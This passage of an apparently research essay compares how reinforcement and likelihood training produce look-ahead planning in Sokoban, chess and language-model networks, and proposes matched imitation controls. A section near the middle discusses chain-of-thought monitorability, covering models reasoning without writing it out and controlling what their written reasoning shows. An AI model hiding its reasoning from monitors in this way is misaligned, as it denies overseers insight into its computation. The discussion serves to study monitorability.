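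They also found an attention head that often passes information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Blocking that single link greatly reduced the network's odds of choosing the right move in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe of a network with random parameters.

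Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not, so their results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this varies greatly with the position.

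The policy part of this network learned by likelihood training. An earlier version of the engine played games using search, and the new network learned to predict the share of the search's visits that went to each possible move. If 80 per cent of the visits went to a knight move, the target probability for that move was 0.8. The training did not sample moves from the new network and scale their updates by a reward.

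The chess results therefore support the view that likelihood training can produce look-ahead when the data come from a source that looks ahead. They don't show what a policy gradient adds. The outcome still influenced the data, because the search favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning.

### A good move found and then dropped

The same network can compute a good line of play without choosing it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the network would make if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle layer, but the network's final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 such cases, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the same selection rules.

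The tests devised by Jenner and colleagues gave similar results on these failures, with somewhat smaller effects. The network represented the later moves of the winning line, and these representations still influenced the probability of the right first move. Yet it usually played a quiet move where the solution was a check or a capture, and 87.3 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the hidden states away from features linked to safe play, the network chose the right move in 71.7 per cent of the cases. This change would favour sacrifices in any case, so the figure is better evidence of what overrode the solution than of how the network found it.

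The network also has a second output that predicts who will win. When given the positions after the two moves, this output rated the one after the right move higher in 97.0 per cent of the failures. The network could therefore identify the better position once it was on the board, but it did not always choose the move that led there. Sandmann and colleagues also calculated that the training target would have put almost all its weight on the right move, so the failures come from what the network learned rather than from its objective. They ask whether likelihood training can make a network reliably choose a computed solution over a general habit. The Sokoban agent's greedy pushes in the corridor levels suggest that reinforcement does not guarantee this either.

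### The part played by predicting outcomes

In the Sokoban and chess networks, the output that chooses moves shares its layers with an output that predicts how the game will go. This second output is the critic in Sokoban and the forecast of the winner in chess. Most language models trained by reinforcement lack this arrangement.

Some of the planning may therefore come from learning to predict the result rather than from the credit given to moves. Working out whether each box can reach a target helps predict whether a Sokoban level will end well, and the policy can then easily use that information. The experiments do not separate the two sources, so it is unclear how much planning to expect from methods without a critic, such as GRPO.

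### Language models before and after reinforcement

For language models, the most direct evidence would come from comparing the same model before and after reinforcement. The studies of hidden states described earlier don't isolate the effect of reinforcement. Maar and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, but instruction tuning usually includes further supervised training. The signals of expected success that Xu and colleagues found could have existed before reinforcement, and Arghal and colleagues examined GPT-OSS-20B only after all of its training.

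This comparison is easy to get wrong. If a model solves 50 per cent of problems before reinforcement and 95 per cent after it, the accuracy of a probe that always predicts success would rise from 50 to 95 per cent, even if the hidden states contained the same information. The trained model also writes different text, which in itself changes the hidden states. Researchers should therefore run both versions on the same text and use a score that does not rise simply because one result has become more common. They would then have to edit the signal and see whether the next token changes, as in Sokoban.

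In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well models can control what their written reasoning shows. They found that models solve problems better without written reasoning when the base model has lower perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicts tokens, on average, as well as a uniform guess among ten tokens would. Some architectural changes also improved problem-solving without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase models' control over their written reasoning.

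draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on LessWrong, collects further evidence that base models with lower perplexity lead to fine-tuned models that can do more without written reasoning. It also links the ability to architecture, and mentions a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. The Sokoban agent's network does much the same before each move.

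If hidden reasoning improves with the quality of pretraining, much of the hidden forward-looking computation in a language model probably comes from likelihood training too. Reinforcement would then mostly change when the model uses that computation and what it writes down. This is consistent with the findings that reinforcement changes few tokens and that base models contain plans.

But the inference has gaps. A model can do several steps of arithmetic in its hidden states without forecasting anything it will write, so solving a problem without writing out the steps does not show that it looks ahead. Larger models usually have lower perplexity and more layers, so the extra layers may explain part of the link to perplexity. A strong effect of pretraining also does not rule out a smaller effect of reinforcement.

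### The missing control

To find out what the policy gradient itself contributes, researchers would need to train the same network on the same tasks by reinforcement and by likelihood, with matched trajectories. The Sokoban experiments have no copy that learned by imitation, and the chess experiments have none that learned by policy gradient. In Sokoban, one could save every game that an agent plays during its training and give the games, in the same order, to other copies that start from the same parameters:

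| Copy | What it learns | What a comparison with the reinforced agent would test |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator of all games | To predict every recorded move | Whether planning can come from the recorded moves alone |
| Imitator of solved games | To predict the moves in games that ended in success | Whether selecting games by their result is enough |
| Imitator with a forecast | To predict every move and the return that followed | Whether planning comes from predicting outcomes |

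The researchers should also train an agent by reinforcement with its critic in a separate network. If that agent still formed plans, the critic's effect on shared layers could not fully explain the planning.

The timing of the imitator's plans would matter as much as the final result. Late in training, the recorded games come from an agent that already plans, so an imitator might learn to plan in order to predict them, as the chess network did. Bush and colleagues found that the Sokoban agent's plans largely emerged early in its training. If an imitator began to plan only after the recorded moves showed planning, reward would have been needed for planning to develop in the first place, but not for the imitator to learn it.

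All the copies should face the same boards. Researchers should compare them at similar success rates, since a probe for an agent's future moves can score higher just because the agent has become more predictable. The corridor levels would be especially useful, because early games would contain many greedy pushes that an imitator learns to repeat and a reinforced agent learns to avoid.

For a language model, the researchers could save every answer from a GRPO run and train copies of the base model on them in the same way. They could then run the devaluation test on each copy, and probe and edit its hidden states. Training a copy to imitate right answers would be close to a plain policy gradient, as explained earlier, so any difference in planning between that copy and the GRPO model would probably come from how GRPO weights prompts and answers, or from what the GRPO model learns from wrong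 answers.
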